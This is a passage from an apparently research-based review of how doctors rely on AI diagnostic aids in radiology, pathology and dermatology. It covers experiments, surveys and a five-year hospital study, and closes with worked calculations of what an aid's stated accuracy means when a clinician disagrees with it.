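Deferring to the AI on every case would not have been best either. When Chen and colleagues combined the eight radiologists' final diagnoses by majority vote, the result was right on 73.3% of the first-round cases, compared with 69.3% for the AI. The radiologists evidently saw things that the AI missed. In the second round, the majority vote was right on 75% of cases, one percentage point below the AI.

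Not all doctors are reluctant to switch. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) reports an experiment with retinal images in which trainees changed 75.4% of their decisions when the AI's top prediction differed from theirs, and experts changed 42.6%. The eight radiologists also varied, with one switching in six of eight disagreements and another in two of 22.

### Why the effect of the report is unclear

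After the report, the radiologists' final answers matched the AI's in 78.4% of readings, up from 75.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute this small rise to the report and to showing the prediction from the start. Their experiment can't separate the two effects because every radiologist experienced both changes at once. The easier cases could also have raised agreement, since the radiologists and the AI will agree more often when both are right more often.

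The change in workflow could have caused the whole rise. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) tested that change separately with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's output from the start, while others gave a provisional diagnosis first. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis after seeing its output.

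If removing the initial diagnosis raised agreement in the prostate experiment too, the report may have had no effect. It may even have made the radiologists more sceptical and partly cancelled the effect of the new workflow. The second round has no switch fraction that could settle this. Keeping the workflow the same and giving the report to only half of a larger group would isolate the report's effect.

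There is also little sign that the radiologists learned from the report when to overrule the AI. In the second round, their final answers differed from the AI's in 173 of 800 readings. They were right in 35% of these disagreements, down from 44% in the first round. The AI did better on the new cases, which would lower this figure even if the radiologists' judgement was unchanged, so the drop does not mean that they became worse at spotting its errors.

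The report was also weaker evidence than it might seem. On average, a radiologist learned that she had diagnosed 47 of 75 cases correctly and the AI 52. The difference comes entirely from the roughly 23 cases on which they disagreed, where the AI was right about 14 times and she was right about nine times. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time. An experienced radiologist could reasonably conclude that the AI was about as good as she was and leave her habits unchanged. Pooling all eight radiologists' records gives stronger evidence, but each radiologist saw only her own.

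The AI's accuracy of 69% may also have looked poor, even to someone who had scored 63%. On a scale of 1 to 5, the radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at 2.4 after the first round and 2.1 after the second. Their average trust rating fell from 3 to 2.5. With eight people, these changes could easily be chance, but there is no hint that the report improved the radiologists' opinion of the AI. They complained of particular weaknesses, such as small lesions and cancers in the transition zone (the inner part of the prostate), and an overall score doesn't show whether those complaints were justified.

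### Patients whom an AI had misclassified

The prostate report summarised the AI's performance for the radiologists. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, published in *PLOS Digital Health* on 9 July 2026, Vinas, Blanco and Matute ran two experiments to test whether doctors would notice an AI's errors from patients' outcomes alone.

The researchers recruited doctors through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. After exclusions, 105 took part in the first experiment and 118 in the second. They reported an average of 13 and 11 years of professional experience, respectively. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with a drug that was still under development. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, 30 of whom an AI had classified as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then immediately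 learned whether the patient had recovered.

The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients with either label recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug did nothing. After the last patient, the doctors rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the right answer.

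| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share treated, "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Share treated, "lowly sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Size of the difference (Cohen's d) | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Size of the difference (Cohen's d) | 0.70 | 0.69 |
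| Right answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

(Here d is relative to how much the difference varied from doctor to doctor.)

These are large effects. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated ten fewer of the 30 patients with the "lowly sensitive" label. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, the false label led to about five fewer recoveries per doctor. In the second experiment, doctors thought that a useless drug helped considerably, and that it worked better for the patients the AI had favoured.

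Vinas and colleagues conclude that doctors struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI. The treatment decisions support this only weakly, because the percentages cover all 60 patients, including the early ones, when the doctors had only the label to guide them. A doctor who stopped relying on the AI after 20 patients would still have treated more of the "highly sensitive" group overall. The ratings are better evidence, since the doctors gave them at the end.

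Even then, each doctor had only modest evidence against the labels. In the first experiment, a typical doctor treated 27 patients in one group, of whom about 19 recovered, and 17 in the other, of whom about 12 recovered. The recovery rates are the same, but with so few patients, the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points. A doctor who initially believed the AI could reasonably still suspect a moderate difference between the groups.

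The second experiment gave doctors stronger evidence that the drug was useless. The average doctor treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and treated and untreated patients recovered equally often. The margin of error for that comparison is about 23 points, so the small number of patients doesn't explain ratings of 47 and 68. Some doctors may have misread the question and reported the percentage of treated patients who recovered. That percentage was about 70, and the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to it in both experiments. These doctors would have ignored how many patients recovered without the drug, but would not have been inventing a benefit. Misreading the question would not explain why ratings for the other group were about 20 points lower.

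Doctors who followed the AI also saw less of the evidence that could have exposed its mistakes. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how that group fared without the drug. Doctors who gave the drug to more of the "lowly sensitive" patients rated it more effective for that group (r = 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second), perhaps because they had seen more of those patients recover after taking it.

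The effect may not be specific to AI. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, using a classification that the instructions did not attribute to an AI. Neither experiment with doctors included a group that saw no labels, correct labels or labels from a human colleague. The doctors also received no accuracy figure and were not told whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues suspect that participants assumed the AI had been tested, and that they would have weighed the outcomes more seriously if the instructions had called it experimental, but testing this would require an experiment that varied the description.

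### Five years of an AI aid for lung clots

In both of those studies, doctors used an AI for a few hours and had no real patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines an AI aid in daily use. It analyses 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, which 389 radiologists in an American hospital system read for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Eight hospital sites introduced the aid between August 2019 and July 2022, and 53,880 of the scans have an AI prediction.

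When the aid detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displayed an orange alert with an image of the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan kept its place and was marked grey. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used software to extract each radiologist's diagnosis from the written report, then checked whether it matched the aid's prediction. These data give an agreement fraction, but not a switch fraction, RAIR or RSR, which also require diagnoses made without the aid.

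On average, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive predictions and 97% of its negative ones. They found a clot in only about one scan in ten, so they would agree with most negative predictions even if they never looked at the AI's output. The gap therefore does not show that they trusted the negative predictions more.

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the aid's positive predictions in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have relied on the aid more after seeing that flagged patients did have clots, or they may have fallen into automation bias and checked less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations, along with pressure from hospitals to avoid missed diagnoses, but their data do not distinguish between them.

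Greater reliance may not fully explain the 18-point fall in the rejection rate. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans, so if radiologists had begun to accept flags that they would once have rejected, and nothing else had changed, they would have diagnosed clots in about two more of every 100 scans. The researchers saw no discernible change in the rate of diagnosis, although it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could hide a small rise. The mix of cases may also have affected the rejection rate, since five of the eight sites adopted the aid between July 2020 and July 2022, adding their own patients and radiologists to the data.

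Radiologists' experience made no clear difference to how often they agreed with the aid's positive predictions. Agreement was 87% among those six to ten years out of medical school and 81% among those 21 or more years out, a gap that was not statistically significant. Agreement varied far more between individuals, and even after years with the aid, some rejected half of its positive predictions while others rejected almost none.

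Radiologists with opposite habits could also agree with the AI at similar rates. Those who looked at the AI's image least often, for about 8% of alerts, agreed with 81% of its positive predictions, and so did those who looked most often, for about 45% of alerts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group ignored the aid and relied on their own reading, while the second examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it.

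The study can't show whether radiologists relied on the AI more when it was correct, because the researchers had no independent diagnosis for each scan. As a partial check, they examined the 1,375 patients (3.8% of those with an initial AI-assisted scan) who had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had rejected the AI's prediction of a clot on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 65% of the later scans and both found one on 31%. The percentages imply only about 26 such patients. A clot on the later scan might mean that the AI had been right the first time, or that a new clot had formed.

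The reverse disagreements are also hard to interpret. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on 54% of the later scans. The radiologist may have been mistaken, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

### Why clinical work teaches so little about an AI aid's accuracy

People can learn how much to rely on an AI if they promptly find out the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance on a chatbot to its accuracy within a few rounds when they received the correct answer each time. Doctors seldom get such feedback. Omron, Kotwal and colleagues (2018), in *The Diagnostic Performance Feedback “Calibration Gap”*, argue that this is why clinical experience alone does not prevent serious diagnostic errors.

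According to an essay on Doximity, an online network for doctors, a doctor may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong, because the patient may go to an emergency department or another doctor. If the first doctor does find out months later, they may no longer remember what the AI aid suggested.

Other cases never get a confirmed diagnosis. Only 1,001 of the 1,500 prostate cases in the public collection that Chen and colleagues used had biopsy results. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy when a scan looks suspicious, so the cases with results are not a random sample, which distorts the accuracy that a radiologist observes.

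Suppose an AI aid reads prostate scans from 200 patients. It flags 80 patients, 40 of whom have cancer, and clears 120, five of whom have cancer. It is right about 155 patients, or 78%. The hospital biopsies all 80 flagged patients but only 24 of the others, and finds one of the five missed cancers. The radiologist now has biopsy results for 104 patients. The aid was right about 63 of them, so its observed accuracy is 61%. She has seen every false alarm but only one of the five misses. She might conclude that the aid often raises false alarms but rarely misses a cancer, when it missed one in nine.

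This problem is harder for pathologists because radiologists can check a scan against a biopsy, but the biopsy result is the pathologist's own diagnosis. A second opinion may contradict that diagnosis, or surgeons may later remove the prostate, which allows a fuller examination, but many patients have neither a second opinion nor surgery.

Even with feedback on every case, many doctors would gather evidence of an AI aid's accuracy slowly. In the lung-clot study, the median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month while the aid was in use. The aid flagged 10.7% of scans, so that radiologist would see about seven positive predictions a year and take nearly three years to see 20. Even 20 cases are too few to judge accuracy precisely. An aid that is right 80% of the time has about a one in five chance of getting at least 18 of 20 right, which would make it look at least 90% accurate.

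Hospitals could collect evidence of an AI aid's accuracy for their doctors. *Calibrate Dx*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, helps clinicians select past cases and evaluate their own diagnoses. Clinicians could also record what the AI aid had suggested in each case, and pooling a whole department's records would provide far more cases than any one doctor sees. It is still uncertain whether doctors would then rely on the aid more appropriately. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists feedback on a system's performance among the influences on well-judged trust, along with explanations and confidence signals, but does not isolate the effect of feedback.

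## What clinicians say about accuracy and what they do

In surveys and interviews, clinicians regularly name accuracy among their main concerns about AI. Yet doctors who saw evidence of an AI aid's accuracy changed little in how they used it. A few studies have measured both the opinions and the decisions of the same people.

### Accuracy in surveys and interviews

*A quantitative study of pathologists’ perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system* names "insufficient diagnostic accuracy" as the main reason pathologists distrust AI aids, but only four of its 224 respondents said they distrusted AI. Another 98 (44%) were unsure, and 70 of those chose an answer that combined a lack of personal experience with uncertainty about accuracy, so it is unclear which of the two mattered more. The 122 who trusted AI mostly gave reasons other than accuracy, most often speed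 and a lighter workload, each chosen by 113 of them.

Of these pathologists, 82% were concerned that AI could lead to wrong diagnoses. Yet of the 85 respondents who had used an AI aid, 83 found it helpful, even though 49 had encountered inaccurate diagnoses. At least 47 of those 49 must therefore have found the aid helpful.

The researchers distributed the questionnaire in August 2024 through a network of Chinese hospitals that study cervical cancer, and participants passed it on to others. Nobody knows how many people received it, so the response rate can't be calculated. Just before the questions on attitudes, respondents read a short introduction to AI aids, including their diagnostic performance and limitations, which may have prompted respondents to think about accuracy.

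Doctors interviewed in Belgium for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) wanted to know an AI system's accuracy, error rates, false positives and reproducibility. They also wanted it properly validated before it entered routine practice. The 11 doctors were five radiologists, four urologists and two radiation oncologists, with no pathologists. Seven were among 15 doctors invited at a university hospital in Liège, and the other four were radiologists who answered an invitation from their professional society.

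The clinicians interviewed also had complaints that an overall accuracy figure would not address. One radiologist said that the software always gives an answer and never indicates that it is unsure. Another expected it to detect nearly every cancer but also to highlight much that was not cancer. The interviewers had asked, "What concerns or fears do you personally have regarding the use of AI?", which invites people to list possible failings but not to say which would change a diagnosis.

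Clinicians in other specialties also emphasize accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence Competencies and Educational Needs Among ERNICA Members* (2026), 80% of respondents from a European network for rare congenital anomalies named reliability and accuracy as a main concern. *Barriers, Facilitators, and Intention to Use AI for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) surveyed 41 Austrian physicians, and better accuracy was the benefit they named most often (63%). They said that guideline recommendations and scientific evidence would strengthen their trust in AI. Neither survey measured how far clinicians follow an AI aid on a particular case.

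### What pathologists in three English hospitals said and did

The Articulate Pro study introduced a commercial AI aid for prostate biopsies into routine work at three English hospitals. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* includes both the pathologists' opinions and records of their work. Eight of the 11 pathologists (73%) answered the survey at the end. Six of the eight agreed that the AI's Gleason grades were in line with their own opinion in most cases.

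In one phase of the study, the pathologists had to settle on a diagnosis before opening the AI's output, so their agreement with the AI in that phase does not measure reliance on it. Two hospitals collected enough data in that phase to compare the pathologists' grades with the AI's. The grade groups matched in 117 of 183 cancers at one hospital (64%, kappa 0.51) and in 50 of 98 at the other (51%, kappa 0.38).

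The kappas are compatible with the survey answers, though they seem low by comparison. Both 64% and 51% are more than half, and a pathologist may regard a near miss as agreeing with her opinion. Only 7% of the cancers at the first hospital and 13% at the second had grades more than one group apart. Before the survey, the pathologists had also worked through a later phase with the AI's output available from the start, which could have brought their grades closer to it.

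Of the eight respondents, three were concerned that the AI might influence their grading, three were not, and two were neutral. In the phase where they diagnosed first, they changed 21 of 386 reports after seeing the AI's output, including 19 changes of grade group. The study's protocol required a further test or a colleague's opinion for many disagreements, so the AI was not the only influence on these changes.

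In the published list of 19 changed reports, the final grade matched the colleague's in 18 cases and the AI's in nine. The colleague and the AI gave different grades in nine cases, and the pathologist adopted the colleague's grade in all nine. The list leaves out cases in which the pathologist kept the original grade, but in those it includes, the AI seems to have prompted a second look more than it determined the final grade.

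The respondents were less aware of a fall in requests for immunohistochemistry, an extra stain that helps pathologists decide whether doubtful glands are cancerous. Only one of the eight agreed that AI might reduce these requests, and six were neutral. Yet the share of cases with a request fell from 39% to 24% at one hospital, from 26% to 14% at another and from 40% to 21% at the third. The study compared periods before and after the AI arrived, so something else could have contributed to the fall.

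### The same advice from an AI and from a radiologist

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested opinions and decisions in the same experiment. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine by emailing staff and residents at hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system called CHEST-AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson.

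For each piece of advice, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. They then accepted the suggested diagnosis, modified it slightly, or gave their own.

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rating when the label was human | 0.53 points | 0.22 points (not significant) |
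| Higher rating when the advice was right | 1.00 point | 0.40 points |
| Effect of the label on diagnostic accuracy | not significant | not significant |
| Gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected the wrong advice both times | 28% | 17% |

Radiologists thought less of advice labeled as coming from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect how often they were right. Gaube and colleagues conclude that the radiologists' expressed aversion to AI did not affect their reliance on it.

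The researchers described both sources as having a diagnostic record "on par with experts in the field", but the label still changed how radiologists rated the advice. Something other than the stated performance therefore affected the ratings, unless participants didn't believe the claim about the AI.

The evidence that the label left behaviour unchanged is weaker. If a label had made radiologists more willing to accept advice, it would have raised their accuracy on the six cases with correct advice and lowered it on the two with incorrect advice, so the effects would have partly cancelled out. The researchers allowed for this pattern in their model and found no significant sign of it. But the margin of error is wide enough that one label could have raised the odds of accepting advice by about 60%, assuming the effect was the same for correct and incorrect advice.

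Wrong advice had a much clearer effect. Based on the shares in the table, radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis in about half the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians in about 62%. Both groups rated the wrong advice lower and were less confident in their diagnoses when these were wrong, but their doubt was often not enough to make them reject the advice. Some of these diagnoses might have been wrong even without advice, which can't be checked because nobody read the X-rays unaided.

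*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a pilot experiment with mostly nurses. Participants said they trusted wrong recommendations less on average, yet they accepted half of them.

### Dermatologists who relied on the AI too little

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports the opposite failure. The researchers recruited most of the 223 participants through one email to members of the German dermatologists' professional association. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. They knew from the start that the AI was 80% accurate. It was wrong on five randomly chosen images out of the 24.

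The counts below cover all the cases in which the dermatologist and the AI were not both right or both wrong at first.

| | Right after seeing the advice | Wrong after seeing the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, dermatologist first wrong | 139 | 1,245 | 1,384 |
| AI wrong, dermatologist first right | 487 | 82 | 569 |

When the dermatologists were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (RAIR, 10%). When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (RSR, 86%). The AI was right in 71% of these cases, but the dermatologists seldom switched to its answer. Following it on every image would have made them right 79% of the time. Their final accuracy was 65%, barely above their initial accuracy.

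The scoring method somewhat exaggerates their reluctance, because it counted any rating between 41 and 60 as wrong whatever the true diagnosis. If a dermatologist rated a malignant lesion at 45, saw the AI's rating of 80 and moved to 58, she would have moved more than a third of the way towards the AI but would still be counted as wrong both before and after. However, the weight of advice, which does reflect such movements, was also only about 0.1 on average. It was slightly higher for right advice than for wrong advice.

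At the end, participants completed a five-item trust scale with statements such as "I believe in the system." Those who trusted the AI more also relied on it more. They had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so they were more likely to follow both good and bad advice. But trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in the weight they gave to advice.

The study's test statistics imply that trust explains about 6% of the variation in RAIR and about 4% in RSR, but the published figures are much higher, at 24.1% and 21%. Those figures almost exactly match the sizes of the correlations (0.24 and 0.21), which the paper seems to have reported without squaring them.

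Even a strong link between trust and RAIR or RSR would have been hard to detect, because each dermatologist's ratios were very imprecise. The average dermatologist had about six chances to correct a wrong answer and between two and three to abandon a right one. The weight of advice was calculated from all 24 images, but its link with trust was no stronger.

Unlike the radiologists' ratings, the dermatologists' attitudes were consistent with their behaviour. They reported less trust than lay participants had in an earlier experiment on classifying art, and they relied on the AI less. Dermatologists with more years of experience trusted it less and followed it less, although their diagnoses were no more accurate. Their caution therefore led them to miss correct answers that the AI could have supplied.

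The design may explain some of the contrast with the chest X-ray experiment, where participants often followed wrong advice. Those physicians saw the suggested diagnosis before answering, whereas the dermatologists had to answer first. The dermatologists also had no way of knowing that they were right on under two-thirds of the images, so they may have overestimated their own skill, as He and colleagues suggest lay participants did. All the dermatologists received the same accuracy figure, so the experiment can't show whether a different one would have changed their behaviour.

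### Choosing an aid and deferring to it

What clinicians say and what they do may differ partly because surveys mostly measure whether they would use AI at all, while experiments measure whether they defer to it on a single case. A pathologist can insist on an accurate tool because false alarms waste her time, but still ignore its stated accuracy when reading a slide.

Clinicians' descriptions of their work fit this explanation. Of the 224 pathologists, 84% said that if an AI aid disagreed with their diagnosis, they would consider its result and examine the case again. Over 90% of those who had used one said they checked its results. In *Clinical obstacles to machine-learning POCUS adoption and system-wide AI implementation* (2025), 69% of respondents trusted AI to interpret ultrasound images accurately, but they also stressed the need to verify every finding themselves. All eight respondents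 in the English hospitals wanted to use the AI for most or all of their cases, although few reports had changed because of it. They ranked its support for a benign diagnosis as its most useful function.

The experiments with doctors described here did not test this explanation directly. Gaube and colleagues asked participants whether they would consult the source again, but combined their answers with those on trust and agreement into a single rating. A direct test would let clinicians choose among aids with different stated accuracies and measure how often they followed the one they chose.

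### Accuracy as a threshold

Accuracy could also work as a minimum standard. A hospital might reject any AI aid below 90% accuracy, and its doctors might rely equally on every aid above that level. They could truthfully say that accuracy decides whether they use an aid, even though a change from 92% to 96% would not affect how much they rely on it.

The Belgian doctors demanded validation before routine use, and the Austrian physicians wanted guideline recommendations. Both seem to be thresholds that an aid either passes or fails. Once an aid has passed, doctors may assume that someone has already checked its accuracy.

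Meeting the standard may not be enough for adoption. Koshmanova and colleagues also surveyed 51 patients with prostate cancer, of whom 32 agreed that AI can provide an accurate diagnosis but only 23 wanted AI tools used for their own. Among the 28 who were hesitant or unwilling, strong concerns about losing human contact and about who would be responsible for errors were more common than strong concerns about inaccurate diagnoses. Outside pressure could also push doctors toward adoption. One radiologist said that their group could manage without AI but feared being left behind.

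The best evidence for a threshold in reliance comes from Yin and colleagues' dating experiment, where lay participants followed the model more when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%, but not when it was 60% or 70%. Reliance could jump somewhere between 70% and 90%, but four accuracy levels are too few to distinguish a jump from a gradual rise. Lai and Tan's results with hotel reviews look more gradual.

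Neither experiment tested doctors or the decision to adopt a tool. The studies by Meyer and colleagues and by Gaube and colleagues, and the study of dermatologists, each used one claim about the AI's accuracy, so they can't show whether clinicians have an accuracy threshold.

### Mistaken or tactful answers

People may not know what influences them, or may prefer not to say. Accuracy is a more respectable reason for a doctor to give than habit or wanting to finish early. The English pathologists did not anticipate the drop in requests for extra stains, which suggests that clinicians can overlook changes in their own behaviour, although they were giving an opinion about what AI might do rather than reporting what they had done.

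Gaube and colleagues suggest that the radiologists' ratings may not have reflected their real attitudes, that participants may have given answers they thought socially desirable, or that the difference in ratings was too small to affect a diagnosis. They did not test any of these explanations. The third does not require misreporting, because a half-point drop on a seven-point scale could be too small to change whether most people accept or reject advice.

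Participants still rated AI advice lower after the researchers accounted for their attitudes towards AI, their knowledge of it and their views on professional autonomy. None of these measures significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. In the Gleason experiment, by contrast, general beliefs about AI correlated with reliance, but the two studies used different tasks and measures.

The dermatologists' experiment also tested whether trust affects reliance only when a doctor is unsure of her own answer, which would weaken the link between trust and reliance across all cases. The researchers found no sign of this (P = .88). However, they inferred participants' confidence from how close the first rating was to either end of the scale, rather than asking them.

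### Different people and different patients

Surveys and experiments usually have different participants. The 224 surveyed pathologists worked in China and were recruited through hospital networks, while Meyer and colleagues recruited theirs from a Facebook group. Perhaps the pathologists who demand accuracy in surveys would also respond to stated accuracy in an experiment.

Studies that record opinions and decisions from the same participants can test whether differences between samples explain the gap between what clinicians say and what they do. The same radiologists gave lower ratings to advice labeled as AI and made diagnoses that showed no significant effect of the label, so sample differences cannot explain that result. They may still explain part of the gap between the pathologists' survey answers and the results of the Gleason experiment.

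*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found reports of increased trust or willingness to use AI in 28 of 57 studies, and of positive changes in behaviour in 11. These counts don't establish that attitudes change more easily than behaviour, because the review counted only favourable findings and some of the studies may not have measured behaviour.

How much a clinician says she trusts AI depends on the patient she has in mind. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 75% of 57 acute-care clinicians said they would trust AI for stable patients on a ward, but only 44% said so for critically ill patients in intensive care. When a survey question is about trust in general, respondents have to imagine the patient. If they picture a serious case, they may demand more of an AI aid in the survey than in an online experiment where a mistake harms nobody.

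## What an accuracy percentage tells a reader about one slide

A doctor can say that accuracy matters and still, in some cases, reasonably disregard an accuracy figure. Whether this is reasonable depends on how accurate she is without the AI tool and on which result the tool has given her.

### When the pathologist and the AI aid disagree

Take a task with two possible answers, such as cancer or no cancer. Let *a* be the AI aid's accuracy and *p* the pathologist's. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so a slide that misleads one of them is no more likely than any other slide to mislead the other. With only two answers, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The aid is right and the pathologist wrong with probability a(1 − p), and the reverse happens with probability p(1 − a). The chance that the aid is right, given that they disagree, is therefore

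a(1 − p) ÷ [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

For a pathologist who is right on 90% of slides, the formula gives these results:

| AI aid's accuracy | Disagreements in 1,000 slides | AI aid right | Pathologist right | Chance that the AI aid is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 260 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 90% | 180 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 95% | 140 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 99% | 108 | 99 | 9 | 92% |

Suppose a pathologist who is 90% accurate disagrees with the aid about a slide. If she knows nothing else, she will be right more often by siding with whichever of them is more accurate, so she only needs to know whether the aid's accuracy is above or below 90%. Learning that it is 80% rather than 70%, or 99% rather than 95%, should not change whom she follows. A doctor who relies on an aid only above some threshold of accuracy could therefore be behaving sensibly, though the right threshold differs between doctors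 and few know their own accuracy.

She usually knows something else, because she can see the slide. Her 90% is an average over slides where she is nearly certain and slides where she can barely choose. The formula also works for a single slide if *p* is the chance that her answer to that slide is right. If *p* is 99%, an aid that is 95% accurate has a 16% chance of being right when it contradicts her. If *p* is 70%, that chance is 89%. Raising the aid's stated accuracy from 90% to 95% would change whether she should follow it only on slides where *p* is between 90% and 95%. If there are few such slides, she loses little by ignoring the change.

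The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a cancer does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, it is worth acting on any chance of cancer above 10%, so a 31% chance that the aid is right about a suspicious slide is more than enough. The pathologist can also order an extra stain or ask a colleague instead of accepting or overruling the aid's answer, and a figure well below her own accuracy can justify either step.

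### Shared errors and several grades

Pathologists and AI aids tend to fail on the same slides. In Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues' study, both the panel and the aid struggled with crushed or obliquely cut tissue. If a pathologist is right on 90% of slides, the aid is right on 95%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on five slides in 1,000. They disagree on 140, and the aid is right on 95 of those, or 68%. If difficult tissue raises the number of shared errors to 30, they disagree on 90 slides, and the aid is right on 70 of those, or 78%. Shared errors therefore make the more accurate of the two even more likely to be right in a disagreement. They don't change which of the two that is, because each shared error removes one slide from those only the pathologist gets wrong and one from those only the aid gets wrong.

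Agreement between the pathologist and the tool is less reassuring when they tend to err on the same slides. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.6% of the slides on which they agree. If they share 30 errors, that figure rises to 3.3%.

The first round of Chen and colleagues' prostate experiment fits this pattern. The radiologists and the AI disagreed 181 times, and the AI was right in 60% of those disagreements. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed about 270 times, and the AI would have been right in 57%.

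The formula also assumes that the pathologist formed her opinion without the aid. Seeing the aid's output can lead her to repeat errors she would otherwise have avoided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram was normal.

In practice, when clinicians and an AI tool disagree, either can be right more often. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* counted 86 cases where at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 (88%). In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the AI's in 499 assessments, and the AI was right in at least 379 (76%). The results differ partly because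 the fracture study compared the AI with a majority of radiologists, and a majority is usually more accurate than one reader.

When a task has more than two possible grades, the aid and the pathologist can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose an aid picks the right one of five grade groups 75% of the time and a pathologist does so 70% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong grades. When they disagree, the aid is right in 49% of cases, the pathologist in 38% and neither in 12%. The aid is right more often than the pathologist in these cases, but still slightly less than half the time. Real grading errors cluster in neighbouring grades, which makes two wrong answers more likely to match.

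A percentage for a simple task is also of little use in predicting accuracy on a finer one. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* (Polit, Bahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that separated one subtype of breast cancer from all others with 83% accuracy but did worse as the number of subtypes increased. Similarly, an aid's accuracy at detecting prostate cancer is a poor guide to whether it can tell 3 + 3 from 3 + 4.

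### Flagged slides and passed slides

Overall accuracy averages an AI aid's results on the slides it flags and the slides it passes, and the two can differ greatly in reliability. If 100 of 1,000 slides contain cancer, an aid with 95% sensitivity flags 95 of the cancers and misses five. If its specificity is also 95%, it passes 855 of the 900 benign slides and wrongly flags 45.

| | Cancer | Benign | Total | Share of these results that are wrong |
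|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as cancer | 95 | 45 | 140 | 32% (false discovery rate) |
| Passed as benign | 5 | 855 | 860 | 0.6% (false omission rate) |

The aid is right on 950 of the 1,000 slides, so its accuracy is 95%. But nearly one in three of the slides it flags has no cancer, while only about one in 170 of the slides it passes has cancer. A pathologist who assumes that each result is 95% likely to be right will trust the flags too much and the passes too little.

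The aid makes 95 right flags and 45 wrong ones, the same split as in the earlier table, because 90% of the slides are benign. Calling every slide benign without looking would be right 90% of the time. At 95% accuracy, 68% of the aid's flags are right.

Both error rates depend on how common cancer is among the slides, even if the aid performs identically:

| Share of slides with cancer | Accuracy | False discovery rate | False omission rate |
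|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 95% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 95% | 84% | 0.05% |

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on what the researchers count. *Evaluating the Test Characteristics of a Prototype for AI-Assisted Radiographic Detection*, a study of dental X-rays, suggests that the tool's flags for some problems were often wrong because the study counted more than 8,000 individual teeth, few of which had any one problem. Similarly, a man with prostate cancer may have it in only two of 12 biopsy cores, so cancer is less common per core than per patient.

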